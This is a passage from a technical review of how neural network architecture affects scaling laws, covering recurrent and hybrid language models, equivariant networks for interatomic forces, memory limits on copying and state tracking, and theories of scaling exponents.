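Beck and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen and colleagues, 2024), also compared scaling curves across these families. It found that several designs whose sequence mixing takes little compute scaled on a par with transformers.

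A more recent comparison includes Mamba-2. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, wanted to know whether a hybrid would improve on Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. They also trained purely recurrent networks of two kinds, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The latter keeps a table of keys and values like the xLSTM's, but can delete from it:

S_t = α_t · S_(t−1)(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

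Here α_t is a forget gate, I is the identity matrix and β_t lies between 0 and 1. The bracket acts on the table's existing entry for the current key. At β_t = ½ it erases that entry before the new value goes in, so the two don't mix. Above ½ it reverses the entry's sign, which helps with tasks that require tracking a changing state.

The models came in seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and all trained on the same data, with 160 tokens per weight. The table gives their average loss on text from mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks, in bits per byte, where lower is better. In the hybrids, every fourth layer uses attention and the others are recurrent.

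| Design | 60 million | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

Mamba-2 kept up with the transformer up to 760 million weights but was 5% worse at a billion. Much of that gap comes from an unusually large improvement in the transformer at the last increase in size, so we would need results at another size to tell whether this is a trend or chance. Gated DeltaNet was better than the transformer at every size, but its lead fell from 6.5% at the smallest to under 1% at the largest. The xLSTM's lead shrank in a similar way.

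The columns aren't perfectly matched. Merrill and colleagues gave all designs the same width and number of layers, so the designs have different numbers of weights. They also added separate feedforward layers to Mamba-2, which normally has none, because it performed worse in their setup without them. Even so, at a billion weights the two recurrent designs differ more from each other than the better one differs from the transformer, so recurrent networks can't be described by a single scaling curve.

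### Do hybrids scale better?

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, which keep a running summary that takes little compute, with a few attention layers, which can look up an exact word from far back. Beck and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Poli and colleagues in which such hybrids improved on transformers. Merrill and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Mamba-2 hybrid, from the same year, as a model that copies well from its context.

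To compare scaling, Merrill and colleagues measured the loss of each model at five points in training, from 10 to 160 tokens per weight, which gave 35 measurements for each design. They fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If a developer splits compute optimally between N and D, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). The fitted values give an exponent of about 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101 for pure Gated DeltaNet. The differences are well within the margins of error, and Merrill and colleagues consider the exponents statistically indistinguishable.

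The hybrid does have a lower loss curve. At 10^20 operations, the fitted loss is 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, so the transformer would need a little under twice the compute to reach the same loss. From 10^21 operations, about where the measurements end, the margin of error on the difference includes zero. Merrill and colleagues also project that a hybrid with 70 billion weights could match a transformer of the same size with 1.9 times fewer tokens, but the margin of error on that figure is 0.7 to 5.8.

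To get a clearer result, they set both exponents to 0.22 for all designs and fitted only the other three numbers. The coefficient B, which measures how much data a design needs, was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with margins of error that don't overlap. They treat this as their most robust finding. However, a lower B is only a clear advantage if the irreducible loss, E, is no higher, and in the same fit E is 1.58 for the hybrid and 1.55 for the transformer. With these rounded numbers, the predicted losses of the two designs are almost the same at 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, because the hybrid's higher E cancels the benefit of its lower B.

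The researchers trained models of that size, and the hybrid did better than this fit suggests. Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion weights, ended with a loss of 2.14, compared with 2.17 for Olmo 3. It reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. This is the best single piece of evidence for hybrids because the comparison is fairly well controlled and at a realistic scale. The recurrent layers replaced windowed-attention layers, so the gain is over a transformer that already used less compute for attention than one with full attention in every layer.

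Despite its lower loss after the first stage of training, the hybrid was worse than the transformer at code, though it was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Later training on selected data removed this deficit, although by then the two models' training recipes differed slightly. When the researchers turned both models into assistants, the hybrid kept its lead in general knowledge but scored 10% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with the transformer's 20%. They suspect that the training data, which they had originally chosen for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well.

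Hybrids may also gain less when developers overtrain small models, meaning they train them on far more tokens than is optimal. *Complex KDA* (2026) fits scaling laws to a transformer and to several recurrent and hybrid designs based on Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent and hybrid models' advantage over the transformer shrank when small models were overtrained. The fitted exponents don't clearly show this decline. This is compatible with the xLSTM's steady exponents, because two scaling lines can move closer together as the token ratio rises while each keeps its slope. Such fits are fragile, since substituting a lower irreducible loss from another study also changed the paper's fitted data exponent.

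Average loss over all tokens can also hide a weakness on the few tokens that depend on distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore fits separate scaling laws for ordinary loss and long-context prediction, using a full-attention transformer and six hybrids. This distinction also matters for the hybrids in the studies of released models, because they differ widely in how much attention they keep.

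### Which large models use recurrent layers

Several developers have released hybrids after very long training runs. Merrill and colleagues collected the figures in the table. "Active" weights are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token.

| Model | Recurrent part | Layers with attention | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% | 8 billion | 15 trillion |
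| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 25 trillion |
| Falcon H1 | Mamba-2 | All, side by side with Mamba-2 | 7 billion | 12 trillion |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 25% | 48 billion (3 billion active) | 6 trillion |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet | 25% | 7 billion | 6 trillion |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have the same three-to-one pattern as Olmo Hybrid, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Zamba2 instead inserts the same transformer block, with shared weights, at intervals into a stack of Mamba-2 layers.

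Developers' choice of hybrids is only weak evidence about scaling, because hybrids also use less memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a model like Olmo 3 stores 512 megabytes of keys and values. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about one megabyte, however long the text is. A developer might accept a slightly worse loss to save that much memory.

Purely recurrent models of this size are rarer, and their results are weaker. Like Olmo 3, Falcon Mamba has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, it scored 64% on multiple-choice science questions, close to Olmo 3's 66%, but only 34% in mathematics, against 55%. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, its score fell from 68% at 4,000 tokens to 5% at 32,000. Olmo 3 fell from 95% to 78%, and Olmo Hybrid from 93% to 86%. The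 three models had different training data, and Falcon Mamba is older, so architecture isn't the only possible cause. Still, one would expect a network that has to fit everything into a fixed memory to do badly on long texts.

The developers of the largest released xLSTM report in *xLSTM 7B* that it performs comparably to other models of similar size, but Merrill and colleagues found that it scored only 37% on the science questions, far below every other model they tested. The xLSTM was trained on 2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Olmo 3, but RecurrentGemma, a hybrid from Google with 9 billion weights, was trained on the same number and scored 62%. A technical fault may account for some of the gap, because the xLSTM didn't work with the current version of the software and Merrill and colleagues had to use an older one. The scaling study by Beck and colleagues doesn't help resolve this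 disagreement because it measured only loss and speed.

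## When does architecture change the scaling exponent or set a limit?

Architecture can change the scaling exponent. The clearest case comes from chemistry, where the exponents of four network designs range from 0.14 to 0.40, a far wider spread than that between the LSTM and the transformer. In more closely matched comparisons, built-in symmetry gave a constant advantage or one that shrank with scale, so symmetry alone probably doesn't explain the spread. Architecture can also set limits that no amount of training removes. A network with a fixed-size memory can't copy a random text beyond a certain length, and this limit barely shows in its average loss.

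### Networks that predict the forces between atoms

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from their types and positions. Chemists can calculate both with quantum mechanics, but the computation required by the standard method grows with the cube of the number of electrons (Keane, Onwuli and colleagues, 2026, *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*). Doubling the size of a molecule therefore requires eight times as much computation. A neural network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, so researchers train networks on examples calculated with quantum mechanics and then use them to simulate larger systems for longer.

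The physics doesn't depend on which way a molecule faces. If we rotate the molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if it obeys this rule exactly:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the input and g is any rotation. An ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples, while an equivariant one has it built into its operations.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested whether building symmetry into a network changes its scaling curve. They trained four network designs on 34 million molecules, containing about 920 million atoms in total, and used each molecule once. All four designs pass information between neighbouring atoms over several rounds.

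| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent a | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Symmetry, with vectors as features | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetry, with distances and with angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Symmetry, with higher-order directional features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

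A vector can represent a single direction. Higher-order features can represent patterns of directions, such as four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size for every design except eSEN. Because eSEN takes a lot of compute to train, they took its settings from earlier papers. They then widened each network until it filled the memory of one graphics processor. The unconstrained network reached 79 million weights, but eSEN reached only 3.7 million because it performs about 32 times as many operations per weight.

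eSEN's advantage over an unconstrained network grows quickly with compute. According to the fits, eSEN needs about 1/9 of the compute to match one trained with 10^16 operations, and about 1/39 to match one trained with 10^17. The LSTM's disadvantage only about doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The best design also depends on compute, since eSEN has a lower loss than GemNet-OC only above about 1.2 × 10^16 operations.

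Counting operations could overstate the advantage of equivariant networks, which often use graphics processors less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also fitted the loss against training time on identical hardware. The gap remained, with exponents of 0.21 for the unconstrained network and 0.45 for eSEN.

### Is symmetry the reason for the steeper curve?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried other ways to give the unconstrained network symmetry. Adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the training objective raised its compute exponent only from 0.142 to 0.147 and took six times the compute per molecule. Averaging the predictions over 32 rotations made the output nearly equivariant, but it lowered the loss only slightly and left the exponent for model size at 0.28. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, randomly rotating the molecules raised the unconstrained network's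 exponent from 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.38 for eSEN.

They conclude that developers shouldn't leave it to the network to discover symmetry, but their results support a narrower conclusion, because most of the difference in exponents comes from describing the geometry in more detail. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN introduces the symmetry and raises the exponent by only 0.03. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have the symmetry built in, yet their exponents run from 0.17 to 0.40. Within eSEN, increasing the highest order of the directional features from 2 to 4 raised the exponent from 0.35 to 0.40, though both versions are equivariant.

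In theory, removing rotations shouldn't have such a large effect either. On one account, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. The molecules have 27 atoms on average, so they have 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three of these. Removing three dimensions would raise the exponent by about 4%, whereas eSEN's exponent is 2.8 times that of the unconstrained network. The data may vary along far fewer than 81 dimensions, which would make the three more important, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar argument and call for a theory that explains their result.

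A plausible explanation is that the designs need different amounts of computation to represent an interaction. The force on an atom depends on the angles between its neighbours. GemNet-OC receives these angles as inputs, while a network that exchanges simpler messages between pairs of atoms has to reconstruct them over several rounds. If a rough prediction needs mostly distances and a more accurate one needs finer angular detail, the simpler network needs a growing multiple of GemNet-OC's computation as the loss falls, and the slope changes. If that multiple were constant, the curve would shift but keep the same slope.

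The same reasoning fits the language results, where replacing the LSTM with a transformer made it easier to use information from distant words and changed the exponent much more than newer transformer components did. Theoretical work on artificial hierarchical languages also links the exponent to how well an architecture matches the structure of the data.

### Closer comparisons

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of symmetry better by comparing a standard transformer with an equivariant one that has nearly the same structure, including attention between all tokens. Both had to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding in a simulation, with training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations.

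The scaling exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping margins of error. At equal compute, the equivariant transformer had roughly half the loss. By these fits, a standard transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match an equivariant one trained with 10^18 operations, but this advantage doesn't grow with scale.

The unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh may have been a weak design. It got worse when they added layers, so they kept it at five. They also tried plain transformers with 10 million and 38 million weights, whose loss stopped improving almost immediately.

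Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, had more success with a nearly unmodified transformer. They first trained it like a language model to predict rounded positions, forces and energies one token at a time, and then trained it on the exact energies and forces. With a billion weights, it was competitive with a six-million-weight eSEN trained with the same compute and four million molecules. Its predicted forces rotated almost exactly with the molecule. The comparison shows that a plain transformer can learn this task with a suitable training procedure, but it can't give a scaling exponent because it covers only one compute budget.

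*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether built-in geometry matters less at scale. Its network uses attention among neighbouring atoms and then among all atoms. It also takes optional encodings of angles and distances as input, which the researchers switched on and off. The table shows how much the error rose when they removed a component from a network with 85 million weights.

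| Component removed | Trained on 4 million molecules | Trained on 102 million molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Angle and distance encodings | Energy +8%, force +10% | Energy −4%, force +3% |
| Attention among all atoms (without the encodings) | Energy +38%, force +12% | Energy +50%, force +18% |

With more data, the encodings lost most of their value and attention among all atoms helped more. The network can learn angles and distances from the coordinates without the encodings, but it needs attention to reach distant atoms in one step. In a smaller network of 35 million weights, though, removing the encodings raised the force error by 9% on both datasets, so more data alone didn't make them redundant. Two network sizes and two datasets are too few to fit a scaling exponent.

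Researchers continue to get good results with both approaches. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to respect rotations and report in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* that it performs comparably to equivariant networks. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports leading speeds and excellent accuracy for equivariant networks, even with extremely large datasets.

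The exponents also depend on the data. Keane and colleagues trained one unconstrained network and two with built-in symmetry on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, which they selected in ten ways. Each network's exponent for dataset size varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the selection method, as large as the difference between the exponents of eSEN and GemNet-OC. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained all four designs on the same molecules, so selection can't have caused that difference, but other molecules might give different exponents.

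### When the best architecture changes with scale

In language modelling, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, had already found that the best design can change with scale. They trained more than 100 models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the web text dataset C4, then trained them further on language-understanding tasks and tested them. On the SuperGLUE test, the Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, beat the standard transformer by 57.1 to 56.9 at the smallest size but lost by 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest.

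When Tay and colleagues plotted loss against operations, the standard transformer's loss fell most steeply. Performer, an early design with a form of attention that takes less compute, improved little with size. Its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16 between the "base" and "large" models, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

These slopes are a poor guide to which design is better. One variant, which changed only the transformer's output step, had a lower loss than the standard transformer at all five sizes, yet its slope was shallower (0.43 compared with 0.54). A model that starts with a lower loss has less room to improve, and the fits didn't subtract an irreducible loss. Models of all sizes were also trained for the same number of steps, so they weren't compute-optimal.

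Later work has overturned two of the conclusions. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had one of the shallowest scaling lines, partly because, as the researchers acknowledge, they scaled up the largest version badly. Mixture-of-experts models have since become common, and Forethought argues that their advantage grows with scale. Performer's failure doesn't extend to all designs whose sequence mixing takes little compute, since xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet scale about as well as transformers.

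The finding that has aged best is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do after further training.

| Model | Weights | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 77.1 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. MLP-Mixer combines positions using learned weights that, unlike attention weights, don't depend on the content. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE often requires comparing two passages, and that designs without attention over the input are poorly suited to this. A gap of almost 20 points would not appear in a scaling curve for the loss.

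MLP-Mixer did much better on images, which Tolstikhin and colleagues designed it for in 2021. After training on 300 million images, it classified about 88% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, within a percentage point of a transformer. The gap was wider with less training data. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) used a plainer network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. It reached 95% accuracy on small images in ten classes but only 58% on ImageNet. They used little compute by the standards of large vision models, so we don't know how much the network would improve with more training.

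Convolutional networks, by contrast, build in strong assumptions about images. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained them with up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's processors. The loss fell as a power law, and the best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, matching published results for transformers with similar compute. The researchers didn't train their own transformers under the same conditions, so the study is better evidence for similar accuracy than for equal exponents. The choice between convolution and attention seems to matter little for classifying images at large scale, while giving up all assumptions about images is a disadvantage, at least with modest compute.

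### Why a fixed memory can't copy long random texts

Once a purely recurrent network has read a text, all its information about that text is in its memory. Suppose the memory holds a million numbers of 16 bits each. It can then be in at most 2^16,000,000 different states. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits. To repeat every random text of n tokens exactly, the network needs a different memory state for each text, so

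15.6 · n ≤ 16,000,000

which means that n is at most about 1.02 million tokens. Beyond that length, some different texts lead to the same state, and the network can't tell them apart. Guessing is no help. Ten tokens past the limit, the chance of copying a random text correctly is at most one in 50,000^10, or about one in 10^47.

More training can't change this bound, and real networks fall far short of it. In the xLSTM with 7 billion weights, each layer stores about a million numbers in eight tables, and each key has 256 entries. A table returns a value unmixed with the others only if its key is at right angles to all the other keys. At most 256 keys can all be at right angles to each other, so the eight tables in a layer can hold about 2,000 cleanly separated values. The network can tolerate some mixing and has many layers, but it also uses its memory for other things. Ordinary text is more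 predictable than random tokens, so the same memory can hold more of it.

The bound doesn't apply to a transformer because its store of keys and values grows with the text. To copy, it can find where the last few tokens occurred before and output the token that came next. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size, while a model with a fixed-size state can't. Among the pretrained models they tested, the transformers were much better than Mamba at copying passages and looking up numbers in a phone book.

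This weakness has little effect on average loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires exact recall, and that a recurrent network gives the correct token 1/150 of the probability that a transformer does. Its loss is then about 5 (ln 150) higher on those tokens, but only 0.005 higher on average. That is about 0.2% of Olmo Hybrid's loss of 2.14. Most readers wouldn't notice such a small difference on a scaling plot, even though it could matter for tasks such as finding an account number in a long contract.

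### Keeping track of a changing state

Transformers have a different weakness. In one example task, a text lists thousands of swaps among five cups in a row, such as "swap cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5", and the model has to output where each cup ends up. An LSTM can in principle store the current order and update it after each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it performs the same number of sequential steps for ten swaps as for ten thousand.

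Mamba and similar state-space models also carry a memory forward, but they have essentially the same limit as transformers, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. A circuit of fixed depth can compute the output of either kind of model. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no such circuit of reasonable size can follow arbitrary reorderings of five objects over long sequences. In the paper's experiments, transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, while a simple recurrent network needed only one.

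In Mamba, the difficulty comes from how the layer updates its memory. For each token, it multiplies the entries of the memory by decay factors, and multiplying numbers gives the same result in any order. The order of swaps matters, because swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement than doing it the other way round. Mamba's factors are also never negative, so a layer can't keep track of whether a switch is on or off by flipping a sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2025) showed that allowing negative values removes this second obstacle.

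Gated DeltaNet, as used in Olmo Hybrid, can go further. Its update multiplies the memory by I − 2βkkᵀ. If β = 1 and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first two entries and leaves the other three unchanged. The update is still linear, so the network can train in parallel.

A single update of this kind performs only one swap, and an arbitrary reordering of five objects can take four. DeltaProduct, a 2025 design by Siems and colleagues, therefore applies several updates per token, which takes more computation. Even when a network can represent a solution, training may not find it, and ordinary text may provide little training signal for learning long chains of swaps.

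### Do hybrids, chain of thought and tools remove the limits?

Language models rarely have to work under all these restrictions. Developers can combine attention with recurrent layers, let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought), or connect it to outside tools. These remedies overcome some of the limits, but not all.

A single layer of full attention removes the counting bound, because the model can then look up any earlier token. This fits the long-text tests by Merrill and colleagues, in which Olmo Hybrid did far better than the purely recurrent Falcon Mamba. However, the hybrid's memory is no longer fixed in size, because its stored keys and values grow with the text, though in only a quarter of the layers. If a hybrid's attention covers only a window of nearby tokens, the bound still applies to everything older.

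A hybrid gains the ability to track state only if its recurrent layers have a more powerful update than Mamba-2's, as Gated DeltaNet does. Several large hybrids, including the Nemotron models and Falcon H1, combine attention with Mamba-2. Both components have the fixed-depth limit, and so does any fixed stack of them.

Chain of thought helps transformers track state. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, and each token it writes gives it another pass through the network. But the number of written steps has to grow with the number of swaps, so ten thousand swaps require at least ten thousand extra tokens. A training curve doesn't include this extra compute, because the model uses it at inference.

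Chain of thought doesn't help a purely recurrent network copy text it has already read. The network writes only from its memory, so intermediate steps can't recover information that the memory has lost. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* that a gap remains between recurrent networks and transformers even with chain of thought, and that adding retrieval or one attention layer closes it.

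A recurrent network with tools to search or reread the original document doesn't have to remember all of it. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) found that state-space models with interactive access to tools could solve much longer problems than those in their training data. The model still has to learn when to search and what to search for, which is easy when it needs a phone number and harder when it isn't clear which earlier detail matters.

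## Why might different architectures share a scaling curve?

One explanation is that the exponent depends on the data rather than the network. Text and images contain patterns that range from coarse to fine and from common to rare. If every capable network learns these patterns in roughly the same order, architecture affects the resources needed to learn each pattern, and therefore the coefficient A, but not the exponent. Several theories make this idea precise, though all of them require the architecture to meet some condition. On one artificial language, however, the exponents of convolutional networks and transformers differ by a factor of two. The theory with the best numerical support predicted exponents from measurements of text, but researchers have tested its predictions only on transformers.

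### The dimension of the data

*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of a face differ mainly in angle, lighting, expression and a limited number of other ways. The possible inputs then lie on a manifold, a curved surface with a small number of dimensions, d, inside a space with many more.

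Suppose that a network has to approximate a function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The simplest method is to cut the cube into smaller cubes of side s and use one constant value in each, which takes N = s^(−d) values. If the function changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error inside a small cube is at most about λs. The mean squared error is then at most about

L ≈ λ²s² = λ²·N^(−2/d)

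Many networks can do better, because their output consists of sloping linear pieces instead of constant ones. If the function is smooth, a linear piece of size s misses it by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴ and

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same exponent applies to next-token prediction, where the excess loss also grows as the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities. Halving the size of the pieces takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls slowly when d is large. The exponent of 0.5 that other researchers had measured for image classification corresponds to d = 8, and the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language corresponds to d = 53.

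The formula assumes that data are plentiful, training works well, the function is smooth, and the number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Two architectures that meet these conditions on the same manifold have the same exponent, even if one needs more parameters per piece. An architecture that could produce only constant pieces would have an exponent of 2/d instead of 4/d.

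To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary d. They also tested convolutional classifiers on several image datasets. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points, since the number of points within a small radius r grows as r^d. This method becomes unreliable in high dimensions, so for language models they could give only a lower bound on d.

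They measured distances in the last hidden layer of trained networks rather than in the raw data, so the measured dimension can depend on the architecture. If an LSTM and a transformer represented the same text in different numbers of dimensions, the theory would predict different scaling exponents for them.

Sharma and Kaplan wanted to explain, among other things, why LSTMs and transformers seemed to differ only by a constant factor over a wide range of sizes. That observation is now weaker, because transformers had a steeper curve on both speech and text in the later fits of compute exponents.

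### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or "quanta", which I will call skills. A skill might be a grammatical rule, a fact or a method of adding numbers. The model assumes that networks learn the most frequently used skills first and that, when skills are ranked by how often they are used, frequency falls as a power law of rank.

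Let p_k be the fraction of tokens that require the k-th most common skill:

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the fractions add up to one. A network without the skill has an extra loss of b on each of those tokens. Once it has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is the sum over the rest, which we can approximate with an integral:

L − E = b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (b/Z) ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk = (b/aZ)·n^(−a)

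with the integral running from n to infinity. If every skill takes c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N/c skills, and so

L − E ∝ (N/c)^(−a)

Architecture affects only c. A design that needs twice as many parameters per skill needs twice as many in total to reach any given loss, but the exponent a stays the same.

Similar reasoning gives an exponent for data. If a network has to encounter a skill T times to learn it, D tokens are enough for the first n skills when D·p_n = T. So n is proportional to (D/T)^(1/(a+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). An architecture that learns from fewer examples has a smaller T, which again changes only the coefficient.

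This all assumes that rare skills need no more parameters than common ones. Suppose that in some architecture the k-th skill needs parameters in proportion to k^δ. Learning n skills then takes about n^(1+δ) parameters, and the exponent drops from a to a/(1+δ). With δ = 0.5, it falls by a third. Something like this could explain the LSTM's shallower curve if rarer skills tend to depend on more distant words, which an LSTM has trouble remembering.

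Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. For language models, they used gradients, which describe how each token would change the model's weights during training, to sort predictions into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law matching the measured scaling exponent.

A later analysis makes that match less convincing. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of the six language models that Michaud and colleagues had used. The original fit left out the irreducible loss, and including it nearly doubled the exponent. The same correction would affect the dimension estimate from manifold theory. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained a model-size exponent of 0.35 from the data of Chinchilla, a 2022 study of transformer scaling. With that exponent,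 the estimated dimension d would be about 12 instead of 53.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It also underestimates the exponent for data in the Chinchilla results. If a is 0.35, the model predicts 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for model size and training steps are equal. This seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

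Discrete skills can produce a power law even if their frequencies don't follow one. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network must cross barriers to reach better solutions. If the time to cross a barrier of height h grows as e^h, and the share of barriers higher than h falls as e^(−qh), then the share still uncrossed after time t is t^(−q). In principle one could derive the barriers from the network's weights, so two architectures might well have different values of q on the same data.

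### Scaling laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 connections, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. At each step, a walker moved to one of the current node's neighbours (13 on average), each equally likely. They treated the sequence of nodes as text and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node.

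In this artificial text, all nodes are about equally common, whereas natural text has a few very common words and many rare ones. Correlations between positions in the artificial text also decay exponentially with distance. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data.

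The quantization model may still describe natural language, but power-law frequencies can't be the cause of every scaling law. Ordinary statistics may be part of the explanation. If we counted how often each node followed each other node, the excess loss would fall as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. A power law in D therefore doesn't require a hierarchy of common and rare skills. The transformer's curve was shallower than the one counting would give.

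Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like natural language. A bigram model, which picks each word using only the previous one, generated the simplest text. Small transformers trained on web text generated the intermediate versions.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
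| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural web text | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The network had two layers for all of these texts, so the data caused the differences. The exponent for model size was half as large for natural language as for the bigram text, while the exponent for data barely changed. This supports the view that data help set the exponent, but the experiment included only transformers.

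Results from Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that the training procedure matters. On natural text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with a newer method that adjusts them to the network's width. The two sets of runs also differed in text length and batch size, and the researchers call the result preliminary. If it is confirmed, the same architecture can have different exponents on the same data.

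### A language that convolutional networks learn faster

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, worked out how architecture can change the scaling exponent on identical data. Their artificial language has a tree-shaped grammar. A program starts with one symbol, replaces it with two, then replaces each of those with two, and so on for a fixed number of levels. The bottom row is the text. Each symbol has m equally likely replacement pairs, and no two symbols share a pair, so someone who knew the rules could reconstruct the whole tree from the text. The rules are the same at every position within a level.

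The networks had to predict the last token from all the others without being given the rules. They can infer the rules from correlations between tokens. Two pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol are in effect synonyms, because both have the same statistical relationship with the last token. With enough examples, a network can detect this and treat the two pairs alike.

The number of training examples, P, needed to detect a correlation between two symbols grows with their distance through the tree. Each link on the path between them reduces the variance of their correlation by a factor of m. The variance of the sampling noise is proportional to 1/P, so each additional link multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

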